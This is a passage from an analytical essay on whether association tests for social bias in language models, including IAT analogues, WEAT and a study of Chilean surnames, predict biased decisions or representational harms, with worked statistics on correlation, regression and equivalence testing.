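| | Test flags 60% of fair uses | Test flags 20% of fair uses |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged uses with a gap | 160 | 160 |
| Flagged uses without a gap | 480 | 160 |
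| Chance that a flagged use has a gap | 160/640 = 25% | 160/320 = 50% |
| Chance that an unflagged use has a gap | 40/360 = 11% | 40/680 = 6% |

Both tests catch 80% of the problems, which sounds impressive. But a flag from the test that also picks out 60% of fair uses raises the probability of a gap only from 20% to 25%. With the other test it rises to 50%. In general, if *p* is the share of uses with a gap, *h* the share of those that the test flags, and *f* the share of fair uses that it flags, then:

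P(gap, given a flag) = *p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If *h* and *f* are equal, this reduces to *p*, and the flag is worthless. That is the situation when a test flags everything.

Suppose the developer can closely examine only 320 of the 1,000 uses. Choosing at random would uncover about 64 gaps, choosing among the uses flagged by the weaker test about 80, and following the stronger test 160. Even the weaker test is some help if it takes almost no effort to run, but it would be a poor basis for telling the public that a model discriminates.

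A defender of the predictor view can respond by flagging only strong associations. This reduces false alarms but misses some real gaps, and it helps only if strong associations occur with unequal decisions more often than weak ones do. The scores also have to differ between uses. A single score for the whole model flags all uses or none, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to look at tenant screening before school admissions.

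We can't judge from the dialect studies how well the real tests predict unequal treatment. In the German study, 117 of the 120 decision results showed significant bias, so even predictions of bias made at random would have been right about 97% of the time. This is partly because Bui and colleagues wrote the decisions around the stereotypes they were testing. Abdullah X's study of Chilean surnames has the opposite problem. The decision gaps were mostly negligible, so most warnings based on the large associations would have been false alarms. The predictor view depends on how well association scores separate unequal decisions from fair ones. To estimate both *h* and *f*, researchers need a range of decisions, some equal and some not, with an association score for each. The correlation that Bai and colleagues found in GPT-4 is a step in that direction.

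## The case that associations harm people without any decision

The outcome and predictor views both judge an association by its effect on decisions. But people also ask chat models for bedtime stories, career advice and homework help, where the model isn't deciding who gets a job or a loan. Suppose a parent asks a model every evening for a story about a girl called Julia and a boy called Ben, and over the year Julia mostly plans weddings while Ben runs companies. A matched-pair test might correctly show that the same model scores job applications from Julia and Ben equally, but we would learn almost nothing from it about the stories this family hears.

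On the representational view, such text can harm people even if it never affects a decision. Researchers usually trace the distinction between allocative and representational harm to *The Problem With Bias*, a 2017 conference presentation by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. Crawford also explained the distinction that year in a keynote to machine-learning researchers, which Gizmodo (2017) reported.

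Blodgett and colleagues, including Barocas and Wallach, later reviewed 146 papers and recommended treating representational harms as "harmful in their own right". They argue that language helps keep some groups below others. For example, programs that detect offensive posts tend to rate tweets in African American English as more offensive than others. Blodgett and colleagues object that this repeats an old judgement that the dialect is bad English and its speakers are inadequate. They also ask anyone who reports bias to explain which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why.

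We can't answer any of those questions from a word-pairing score alone. For the bedtime stories, we can at least propose answers. The behaviour is giving girls and boys different roles, the people at risk are the children who hear the stories, and the harm is that a girl may come to think fewer careers are open to her. We would need evidence that the stories affect children's thinking in this way.

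### What readers come to believe

Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, define a representational harm as a change in someone's beliefs, attention or feelings that may leave a person worse off. They found that most existing definitions refer instead to observable behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination, which they treat as only a sign of the harm. They give the example of an algorithm that rates someone a credit risk but still approves the loan. The applicant may still come to think less of themselves, perhaps because of a mistaken rating.

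Chien and Danks's longer example is a real conversation in which a user asks ChatGPT to name some famous soccer stars. The reply lists Lionel Messi, Cristiano Ronaldo, Neymar and others, all men. When the user asks where the names came from, the reply refers to general knowledge and reputable sources, which could make the list look like a neutral record. They suggest that a girl who reads it might become less likely to consider playing professionally, or that users might come to see soccer as a men's sport. They find no direct allocative harm in the conversation.

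Chien and Danks didn't test whether any reader experienced these possible effects. A girl who already follows women's soccer might think the list is incomplete. Chien and Danks criticise earlier work for assuming that people who see negative associations will accept them as true, and the same doubt applies to the soccer example.

To find out, they propose giving users existing psychological questionnaires, on matters such as how competent people feel, before and after a conversation. But frequent surveys would annoy users, and some effects might take years to appear, by which time it would be hard to link them to one conversation.

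Small effects are also hard to detect. Chien and Danks point out that a tiny change in one person's likelihood of applying for a job may not matter much, but the total change across a group may. Suppose stereotyped advice reduces the share of women who apply for an engineering course from 20% to 19.9%. If a million women read it, 1,000 fewer will apply. A randomised study would need about 2.5 million women in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level. A study of a few hundred people that finds no effect therefore can't rule out a harm of this size, though the true effect may also be zero.

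Chien and Danks don't regard every unfavourable association as harmful. If a model describes less-educated people as less creditworthy, it may be reporting a fact about the economy that policymakers need to know. Favourable stereotypes can also do damage. A group's reputation for success may increase its members' stress and lower their self-esteem.

### Which associations reach a reader

An association can affect a reader only if it shows up in the text. In Abdullah X's study of Chilean surnames, strong associations appeared in the answers of some models but not others. The table shows the five models with the largest gaps between elite and common surnames when they had to guess a person's status. The other columns show how often each model inferred status when it could say that a surname didn't give enough information.

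| Model | Gap when forced to guess (points) | Inferred status from elite surnames | Inferred status from common surnames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 100% | 45% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | 75% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0% | 0% |

Mistral Medium 3.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini had nearly the same forced gap, but only Mistral's model made any inferences when it could decline. When it made inferences from common surnames, it gave essentially no probability to the high-status schools and universities. If someone asked about a classmate with a common surname, the model might therefore say, based on the name alone, that the classmate probably hadn't gone to a prestigious school.

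All three models that regularly made these inferences also passed the equivalence test on decisions, so an auditor who looked only at decisions would have found nothing wrong with them. According to the representational view, decision tests will miss this kind of case.

The evidence is limited because each percentage comes from only 20 questions, all directly about a stranger's background. Abdullah X did not measure how often the same inferences appear in ordinary essays or advice, or how readers respond to them. Lum and colleagues found that even results from one writing task may be a poor guide to another, so testing a model's stories probably requires reading them.

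### Whether a hidden association can wrong someone

GPT-5.4 Mini's association with surnames never appeared when the model was free to decline. If an association stays hidden in every use, it can't harm any reader. But it may still be morally objectionable, because people can be wronged without being harmed. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, warn that research on algorithms often confuses harms with wrongs. Roughly, a harm leaves someone worse off, while a wrong violates something they are owed. Someone who secretly reads your diary and tells nobody may wrong you without leaving you worse off.

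Some philosophers think that a belief can wrong someone even if it never leads to a decision. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu imagines a hermit who finds a university newsletter, sees a photograph of a man named Sanjeev and comes to believe that Sanjeev smells of curry. The belief is true, since Sanjeev has just made some, and the hermit will never meet him. Basu thinks the hermit still wrongs Sanjeev, and she compares the case to an affair that a person's partner never discovers.

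Basu's main example is Spencer, a waiter who cites studies showing that Black diners tip less on average and concludes that a Black diner at one of his tables will tip badly. Basu wants to explain how Spencer's belief could wrong the diner even if the statistics are right. The same question applies to the Chilean surnames, because some of them do cluster in wealthy neighbourhoods.

Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, describe a puzzle for this position that they think can be solved. If the evidence supports Spencer's prediction, the insult to the diner is no reason to think the prediction false. If the evidence doesn't support it, the prediction is already unjustified, and the moral objection seems unnecessary.

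Basu and Mark Schroeder offered one answer in 2019. In their example, a recovering alcoholic comes home smelling of wine that a colleague spilled, and the alcoholic's partner concludes that they are drinking again. Basu and Schroeder argue that the partner needs stronger evidence than usual to believe this, because so much is at stake between the two, and that the relationship also gives the partner a reason to withhold judgement. On this account, a belief that wrongs someone is always unjustified.

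Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, reply that the partner might withhold belief but go from 10% to 80% confident that the drinking has resumed. The alcoholic would have much the same complaint, but a higher standard of evidence for belief doesn't explain what is wrong with a change in confidence. On a bolder theory, the partner should stay at 10% whatever the evidence, but then morality would require people to be irrational. Enoch and Spectre conclude that a belief wrongs someone only because of something connected with it, such as a failure to ask for an explanation.

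When GPT-5.4 Mini declines to infer status from a surname, it does roughly what Basu and Schroeder would ask of a person, which is to withhold judgement. The answers it gives when forced to choose look more like degrees of confidence than beliefs, and their account doesn't clearly cover confidence.

It is also doubtful that the model believes anything about the people with these names. A historian can predict what a Victorian novelist would write about women without agreeing with it, and a model's word probabilities may be predictions of the same kind. Even if they are beliefs, they are about a name, not about particular people like Sanjeev and the diner. The essay *If beliefs can wrong, when do they do so?* argues for extending the theory to beliefs about groups, which would help with this last problem.

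But Basu and Schroeder define this kind of wrong as something one person does to another, and it is hard to see what a program could owe Julia. Its developer may owe her something, but then the wrong is in how the developer built or tested the model. Enoch and Spectre can accept that without agreeing that beliefs themselves wrong anyone. The case against an association that never reaches a reader is therefore much weaker than the case against stereotyped stories.

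### Counting harmful text as an outcome

A defender of the outcome view can reply that a story is also an outcome, since the model wrote it and somebody read it, and that researchers can examine it directly. This reply widens the view, which so far has counted only decisions, but keeps the rule that evidence of harm should come from what a model does in use. By that rule, a word-pairing score doesn't prove what a model writes in its stories or whom it would hire.

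Corvi and colleagues list patterns that human raters could look for, such as comparing a group to children, playing down its suffering, or praising its members only for their bravery. Researchers could collect a model's answers to ordinary requests and count how many contain each pattern.

Comparing a model's outputs between groups would not be enough to detect this kind of harm. Suppose a model writes 1,000 stories about Julia and 1,000 about Ben, and 100 stories in each set describe women as helpless. The comparison would show no difference between the sets, even though 200 stories demean women.

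Counting harmful passages can also miss stereotypes that are visible only across many stories. A single story in which Julia plans a wedding is unobjectionable, but a stereotype appears if, for example, 700 of her stories are about weddings and only 100 of Ben's are. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they focus on whether particular behaviours occur and not on how they are distributed. A test of stories would have to measure both occurrence and distribution.

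People who accept this reply may still disagree about when the harm occurs. Corvi and colleagues hold that text reinforcing an unjust ranking of groups does so as soon as the model generates it, while Chien and Danks hold that harm occurs only when somebody's beliefs or feelings change. Corvi and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, because theirs classifies outputs and the other classifies effects. But the approaches seem to conflict over a demeaning story that a parent deletes unread. Chien and Danks's view, on which the story harms nobody, is more plausible here, since it is hard to see how a story nobody reads could reinforce anything. Corvi and colleagues accept that some effects, such as driving people out of public debate, can't be measured from outputs alone and require studies of people over time.

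People who hold the strong form of the outcome view can't use this reply, because they think people are harmed only when they receive less of something. Those who hold the moderate form disagree much less with the representational view, since both sides could run the same tests on the same stories. The two sides may still disagree about how much effort a developer should spend on stereotyped stories when the same effort could prevent unfair rejections, and the tests won't settle that.

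## What studies of people and of earlier models found about prediction

Psychologists began comparing people's association scores with their behaviour long before chat models existed, and computer scientists later ran similar comparisons on simpler language technology. Supporters of the outcome view cite the weak correlations in this work, while supporters of the predictor view point to the conditions in which the correlations are stronger.

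### The Implicit Association Test

People who take the Implicit Association Test (IAT) use two keys to sort words or pictures into categories as fast as they can. In one round, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share a key with unpleasant ones. In another round, the pairings switch. The score comes from the difference in reaction times between the rounds. To measure bias, researchers replace the flowers and insects with social groups.

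Several reviews have pooled studies that compared IAT scores with behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores predicted behaviour perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they didn't help to predict it. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that the scores account for.

*Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009) found an average correlation of 0.27 between test scores and behaviour across all topics. For tests about Black and white people, the correlation was 0.24, which explains about 6% of the variation in behaviour. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) found a correlation of about 0.15, which explains about 2%. Much of the disagreement was about which results to count. Greenwald and colleagues counted only behaviour that the scores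 should in theory predict, while Oswald and colleagues also counted other results.

The largest of the three reviews, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2019), found an even weaker link. It covered 217 research reports and about 36,000 people. The average correlation between IAT scores and behavior was about 0.10, so the scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in behavior. Greenwald, who helped invent the IAT, was a co-author, so hostility to the test is unlikely to explain the low figure.

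But that average combines very different studies. The correlation averaged 0.37 in a small set of studies with several favourable features, including a close match between the association and the behaviour, and 0.02 in a small set without those features.

A correlation also doesn't show whether associations cause behaviour. If they do, changing someone's associations should change their behaviour. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) pooled 492 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures*. The procedures could shift people's scores, usually by a small amount, but they produced trivial changes in behaviour, and the changes in scores didn't explain the changes in behaviour. Most of the studies used a single short session, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if someone's associations changed substantially over several years.

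### Whether small effects add up

In *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (2015), Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek accept that the correlations are small but argue that small effects matter when they apply to many people at once or to the same person repeatedly.

Suppose managers' IAT scores have a correlation of 0.15 with how much they favour white applicants, and that both follow a bell curve. About 55% of managers with above-average scores would show above-average favouritism, compared with 45% of those with below-average scores. A manager's score would be nearly useless for judging that manager, but among a million managers, the high-scoring half would contain about 48,000 more people with above-average favouritism than the low-scoring half.

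To see the effect of repetition, suppose a job has five stages of selection, and white applicants have a 50% chance of passing each one while Black applicants have a 48% chance. About 31 of every 1,000 white applicants will pass all five, but only about 25 of every 1,000 Black applicants will.

Oswald and colleagues replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2015) that such thought experiments rest on untested assumptions. One assumption in the five-stage example is that Black applicants are at a disadvantage at every stage. If they were slightly behind at some stages and slightly ahead at others, the effects would largely cancel out. Oswald and colleagues also object to extending results from controlled laboratory studies to the messier conditions of ordinary life.

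A correlation also shows only whether people with higher scores discriminate more, not how much discrimination there is. If every manager favoured white applicants by the same amount, IAT scores couldn't correlate with favouritism, although the total harm might be large.

The argument that small effects add up seems stronger for a language model, because a single model may make millions of decisions with the same small gap. This is a reason to take small gaps in decisions seriously, but it doesn't show that association scores can find them.

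### From reaction times to word choices

The IAT measures reaction times because people find them hard to control. Bai and colleagues' word-pairing test scores only the words a model writes. A model that has learned which pairings look bad could therefore lower its score by choosing different words.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, found that scores on the word-pairing test depend heavily on whether a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Averaged over 15 stereotypes, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.59 to 0.18 when it reasoned first. For OpenAI, they compared two separate models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which scored 0.41 and 0.13. Scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 hardly changed with reasoning.

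Reasoning didn't reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the one between "restore" and positive words. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning may bring in the values that developers emphasise in training. They didn't measure decisions, and they warn that reasoning models may be less biased or may only score lower on this test.

IAT researchers test whether people with higher scores discriminate more than people with lower scores. Language model researchers often compare altered copies of one model, or different topics within a model, because there are far fewer models than people and many of them learned from similar text. A correlation of 0.10 among people is therefore not an estimate of what to expect from these comparisons.

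Apsel and Jones describe a growing view that IAT scores reflect which ideas people have repeatedly encountered together, rather than a hidden personal prejudice. If this view is right, an individual's score may predict so little because it reflects the culture around them more than anything particular to them. Language models learn from similar patterns in text, so the same could be true of models trained on much the same text.

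### Hundreds of models and no reliable correlation

Researchers adapted the IAT to language technology in 2017, when Aylin Caliskan and colleagues introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). It replaces reaction times with word vectors. For a test of gender and careers, the calculation is:

association of a word = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

WEAT score = (average association of career words − average association of family words) / standard deviation of all those words' associations

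Suppose career words have an average association of 0.10 and family words of −0.05, and the standard deviation is 0.10. The score is (0.10 + 0.05) / 0.10 = 1.5. The score would be 0 if both kinds of words had the same average association.

Researchers created WEAT to show that word vectors contain the same associations that people show on the IAT. According to Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, researchers later came to use it to predict bias "via a somewhat muddy logical journey". Much work on reducing bias assumed that lower scores would make applications fairer, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no study that had confirmed this.

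They tested the assumption on hundreds of models trained to detect hate speech in English, to detect it in Spanish, or to resolve coreference in English, which means working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. For each task, they strengthened or weakened the stereotypes in a set of word vectors by removing sentences from the training text or by moving the vectors directly. They then trained a system on each altered set and measured how much its accuracy differed between groups. A biased coreference system, for example, might identify a female nurse correctly more often than a female farmer.

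The experiment used two kinds of word vectors (word2vec and fastText), two measures of accuracy and eight pairings of a task with an association test, giving 32 correlations. If WEAT were a reliable predictor, all of them should have been clearly positive. The coreference task showed a moderate positive correlation when it used word2vec, but not when it used fastText. The English hate speech task showed no overall correlation. On one measure of accuracy, this was because the correlation was positive when the researchers had moved the vectors and negative when they had removed sentences. The Spanish task showed no overall positive correlation either.

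### Whether the two measurements concerned the same bias

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, thought the earlier study had often compared two different biases. One of its association tests measured whether male words were closer to mathematics and female words to the arts. The coreference task measured whether a system associated doctors with men and secretaries with women. A model could have one of these gender stereotypes without the other.

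They therefore took the words for the association test from the data they used to test each application. For coreference, these were the stereotypically male and female occupations in the test sentences, plus "he", "him", "she" and "her". For each comparison, they made 45 sets of vectors with different strengths of bias and calculated how well the WEAT scores predicted the accuracy gaps.

| Application | Correlations with the original word lists | Correlations with matched words |
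|---|---|---|
| Coreference, men and women | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, tweets aimed at men and women | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, white-sounding and African American-sounding tweets | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

With matched words, the association test became an excellent predictor for coreference but remained a poor one for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so detection depends on more than individual words. The coreference test mainly measures whether a system links "she" with the doctor or the secretary. It is therefore close to an association test itself, which makes the high correlation less impressive than it looks.

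Katô and Miyao also used the matched words to strengthen and weaken the vectors' links between gender and occupations, then measured those same links. Differences between unaltered models may be smaller and harder to detect. Even the matched test was no substitute for testing the application, because vectors with a WEAT score of zero still produced an accuracy gap of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

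Katô and Miyao found almost no correlation for coreference with word2vec when they used the original word lists, whereas Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had found a moderate one. Katô and Miyao produced their biased vectors somewhat differently, which may explain the difference in results, but that difference suggests that even the earlier positive result was fragile.

Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, kept the models and the measure of fairness the same and changed only the text used in the association test. The models were versions of RoBERTa trained to identify people's occupations from online biographies. The association score measured how easily another program could extract a person's gender from a model's internal vectors. When the researchers calculated the score from the same biographies, it accounted for 57% of the variation in one fairness measure (r² = 0.567).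 When they used sentences from a coreference test, it accounted for only 2.5% (r² = 0.025).

The measure of fairness can be just as unstable. Orgad and Belinkov calculated, for each occupation, the gap between men and women in how often the classifier was right when it named that occupation. Across occupations, the gap correlated at 0.71 with the share of women in the training data. When they removed biographies from the test data so that each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, the correlation became −0.89. When an association score fails to predict unfairness, the cause may therefore be the fairness measure as well as the score.

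### Later models and more realistic tests

Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, found that different association tests for models such as BERT often gave inconsistent results. They made 20 random sets of ten occupations and reasoned that two tests of the same bias should rank the sets in the same order. But results from the phrase "There is the ..." were slightly negatively correlated with results from "The ... is there", though both phrases were meant to convey nothing about gender.

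Researchers compared several association scores with gender gaps in occupation prediction for five models. Some scores correlated strongly with the gaps and others weakly. With only five models, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If researchers try enough scores, one may look like a good predictor by luck.

Steed and colleagues, who found that weakening RoBERTa's associations left its errors largely unchanged, had more cases to compare because they looked at differences within a model. Before they intervened, RoBERTa's associations between pronouns and 28 occupations correlated at 0.43 with the gaps in its later predictions. In a second task, detecting toxic comments, the correlation across 50 terms for social groups was 0.59.

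Most of this link came from the fine-tuning data. In the occupation task, a 10% increase in women's share of an occupation's biographies corresponded to a 6.5% rise in how often the model recognised women in that occupation relative to men. Weakening the original association as much as the debiasing method did for nurses corresponded to a change of only 0.5%.

The likely explanation is that people write about women and men differently both in the text a model first learns from and in the text used for fine-tuning. The original association would then predict later errors without causing most of them. This is enough for the predictor view, which doesn't require the association to cause the errors. But the association will be a misleading predictor if the fine-tuning data contain different stereotypes from the original text.

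These results may not carry over to chat models, because people often use these models without further fine-tuning. As Lum and colleagues point out, a company may just add instructions or a few examples to the prompt. The same trained model then produces both the word pairings and the decisions, without the further training that explained most of the gaps in RoBERTa.

Lum and colleagues studied seven models tuned to follow instructions, three from Meta's Llama 2 family and four from Google's Flan-PaLM family. They used the same 40 occupations and the same formulas for abstract tests and realistic writing tasks. In one abstract test, they gave the model a phrase such as "accountant is" and compared how likely male and female words were to come next. In the matching realistic test, they asked for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant and counted the pronouns.

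Katô and Miyao got much better predictions by matching the words, but Lum and colleagues found that abstract tests poorly predicted results on writing tasks, even after they matched the occupations and formulas. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but these models were closer to today's systems than the word vectors that produced the high correlations.

### Closer tests predict better

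In studies of both people and earlier models, association tests predict behaviour best when they closely resemble it. For people, the correlation rises from 0.02 to 0.37 in studies with better-matched measures and other improvements. For word vectors, it rises from around zero to about 0.9 in coreference. The weak results of Cabello and colleagues also fit this pattern, since they compared occupational stereotypes with how well models filled in blanks in sentences that weren't about occupations.

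Some studies found no correlation between associations and unfair behaviour because they compared unrelated stereotypes, so the claim that associations never predict such behaviour is too strong. This partly supports the predictor view. But that view was supposed to help with decisions that nobody has thought of testing, and a developer can't choose an association test that resembles a decision without some idea of what the decision will be. A general score for gender bias is therefore a poor warning of unfairness in an unforeseen use, even if a specific score works well for a known use.

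Supporters of the outcome view can reply that someone who knows a decision well enough to design an association test close to it could usually test the decision itself. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues similarly think that finding an association test that works for a particular application may take as much effort as measuring bias in the application directly.

Like a test of associations, a test of decisions samples only part of what a model does, so its results may not predict how the model behaves in tasks unlike those tested. If results vary between decisions as much as they did between the writing tasks of Lum and colleagues, a model that ranks applicants for office jobs fairly might still be unfair when it assigns hospital shifts.

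An association test that closely matches the real decision may still be worthwhile when that decision is hard to reproduce. For example, a hospital might refuse to share staff records with a developer, but the developer could check whether the model assigns "Julia" to bedside care and "Ben" to surgery. Bai and colleagues designed decision tasks for chat models around the same stereotypes as their word lists, so their association scores should be more likely to predict decisions than those in most of the older studies.

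## How well association scores predict decisions in chat models

Four studies measured both associations and decisions in chat models. In three, the models' decisions mostly followed the same stereotypes as their associations. The study of Chilean surnames found large associations but almost no decision gaps. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers designed the decision tasks, especially who supplied the evidence about the people involved.

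### Twenty-one stereotypes

Bai and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 for 21 stereotypes taken from research on people. Nine of the stereotypes concerned race, four gender, three religion and five health, a category that included age and weight. Two of the models were from OpenAI, two were from Anthropic and four were built on Meta's Llama. With variations in wording, there were 33,600 prompts.

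The researchers wrote decision tasks to match each word-pairing test. In one, the model writes short profiles of a Black preschooler and a white preschooler who are entering a drawing competition, then suggests which child should draw "painful" and which should draw "joyful". The published statistics imply that about 61% of all decisions fitted the stereotype, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased model.

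Both tests found significant bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but the exceptions differed. The word test found no bias about Asian or Hispanic names, yet the models' decisions about both were biased. For Buddhism and body weight, the associations were biased but the decisions weren't. A developer who examined only the decisions flagged by the word test would have found bias in 17 of 19 (89%) and missed the two biased decisions about Asian and Hispanic names. This comparison is crude, because it treats weak and strong associations alike and nearly every decision was biased. But it shows that two tests can both find bias in most cases even when the results of one don't help predict the results of the other.

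Asking GPT-4 for a yes or no about one person at a time reduced its bias but didn't remove it. When asked whether to give someone a favourable option, GPT-4 answered yes about 97% of the time for members of marginalised groups and 93% for other people. For unfavourable options, the figures were 85% and 59%. (The paper calls these yes-to-no ratios but seems to use them as shares of yes answers.) The remaining bias against marginalised groups appeared only in the unfavourable options, so a test using only favourable ones would have suggested that GPT-4 slightly favoured those groups.

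### What the predictive result means

To see whether associations predicted decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete both tests in one prompt, many times over. They then fitted a logistic regression, which relates a score to the odds of one of two outcomes:

log(odds of a discriminatory decision) = constant + 0.986 × association score

The odds of a discriminatory decision are its probability divided by the probability of the opposite decision. If the association score rises by one unit, the odds grow by a factor of e^0.986, or 2.68. For example, if the probability of a discriminatory decision is 50% at a score of 0, the odds are 1. At a score of 1, the odds are 2.68, which is a probability of 2.68/3.68, or about 73%. If the probability starts at 20%, it rises to about 40%.

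Bai and colleagues write that the *chance* increases by about 2.68, but this can only be true of the odds, since a probability of 50% can't grow by that factor. The 95% interval for the coefficient runs from 0.753 to 1.219, which excludes zero. A starting probability of 50% would therefore rise to between 68% and 77%.

One unit is also the full distance between no association and perfectly stereotyped sorting. A rise of 0.2 in the score would raise the probability only from 50% to about 55%. Even if half of the word lists scored 0 and the other half scored 1, the correlation between scores and decisions would be only about 0.23, so the score is a poor guide to any single decision.

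The regression pools all the stereotypes, so it is hard to know how a developer could use the result. Stereotypes with stronger associations may also lead to more biased decisions, in which case association scores would help a developer choose which uses to test. But the link could also arise within a single stereotype, if GPT-4 makes more biased decisions on the runs where it has just produced a more biased word list. The scores would then be no help in choosing between hiring and tenant screening. Bai and colleagues do report that the strength of the link varied between race, gender, religion and health.

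### Reasons to expect a weaker link elsewhere

The most serious problem is that both tests ran in the same prompt, so the word list is part of the text that GPT-4 continues. Once it has written "Julia" after seven wedding words, it may be more likely to send Julia to the wedding workshop simply because that continues the pattern. An employer who asks a model to compare two applicants won't have asked it to sort words first.

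Bai and colleagues combined the tests to pair each word list with its own decision, as a psychologist gives both tests to the same person. Scores from the word vectors of separate OpenAI models also correlated with GPT-4's decisions, though less strongly. GPT-4 wasn't given those scores, so this is some evidence that the link doesn't come only from GPT-4 repeating an earlier answer. But the vector scores also correlate with the word lists, so the lists could still have influenced the decisions. Running the tests in separate conversations would be a better check.

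The decisions also closely resemble the word test. In one published reply, GPT-4 wrote "white" after "joyful" and "black" after "painful". In the drawing competition, it then has to match the same two words with a white child and a Black child. To some extent, the regression measures whether GPT-4 pairs the same words the same way twice. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this resemblance may limit how far the result applies to real uses, but they also take it as a sign that association tests predict better when they are closer to the decision, which fits the research on word vectors.

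The figure of 2.68 comes from GPT-4 alone, and Bai and colleagues caution against generalising from it. In a smaller check on Llama 3 8B, word pairings again predicted decisions better than vectors did. The evidence is weaker for comparisons between models. In an earlier version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged the eight models by approximate size and found that associations grew stronger with size but decision bias did not. Ranking models by association would therefore partly have ranked them by size. The scores still had some use for comparing models, because the two least biased models on the word test were also among the least biased in their decisions.

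### Chilean surnames

The study of Chilean surnames, a preprint from August 2026, tested newer models on decisions much less like a word test. Abdullah X collected 1,032 answers from each of eight models. The main decision test presented each of 192 invented candidates once without a name, once with an elite surname and once with a common one. The prompt specified how much weight to give each of the four kinds of evidence about a candidate.

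In the table, a positive number means a higher result for elite surnames.

| Model | Association gap (points) | Decision gap (points) | Decision gap (standard deviations) | Passed equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.010 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.052 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.068 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −1.365 | −0.049 | No |
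| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.536 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.026 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.146 | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −1.266 | −0.034 | No |

The association gap was significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano. Only Llama 4 Maverick had a significant decision gap, and its association gap was the second smallest. Its decision gap may be due to chance. The p-value was 0.04, and if none of the eight models had a real gap, there would still be about a 28% chance of at least one p-value that low.

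### How an equivalence test works

If an ordinary significance test finds no gap, the true gap may be close to zero, or the study may be too small to detect a larger one. An equivalence test is designed to distinguish between these possibilities.

Abdullah X's margin was 0.10 standard deviations of a model's scores. The researcher tests two claims: that the true gap favours elite surnames by at least 0.10, and that it favours common surnames by at least 0.10. The model passes if the researcher can reject both claims at the 5% level, which is equivalent to the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lying between −0.10 and 0.10.

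Neither Qwen 3.7 Max nor GPT-5.4 Nano had a significant gap on an ordinary test. Qwen's scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points, so its margin was about 1.7 points in each direction. Its 90% interval ran from roughly −0.6 to 1.7, so it only just passed. GPT-5.4 Nano's margin was about 3.7 points, and its interval ran from roughly −6.0 to 3.5. It failed because the gap could have been as large as 6 points in favour of common surnames.

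A model that passes may still have a gap large enough to matter in a very selective process. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and elite candidates have an advantage of 0.10 standard deviations. If a university sets a threshold that 10% of common-surname candidates reach, about 11.9% of elite candidates will reach it. If only 1% of common-surname candidates reach the threshold, about 1.3% of elite candidates will. In that second case, the common-surname rate is about 77% of the elite rate, which is below the 80% that US regulators use as a rough guide in employment cases. The five models that passed all had smaller estimated gaps. The largest was 0.031, which would give a ratio of about 92% at the 1% threshold.

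### Why the correlation is hard to interpret

Across the eight models, the correlation between the association gap and the decision gap was 0.201. Abdullah X also compared ten pairs of elite and common surnames within each model. Across the 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was 0.065. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

Eight models are too few to measure a correlation with any precision. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval is to transform the correlation onto a scale where its errors roughly follow a bell curve:

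z = ½ × ln[(1 + 0.201) / (1 − 0.201)] = 0.204

standard error = 1 / √(8 − 3) = 0.447

interval for z = 0.204 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or −0.673 to 1.080

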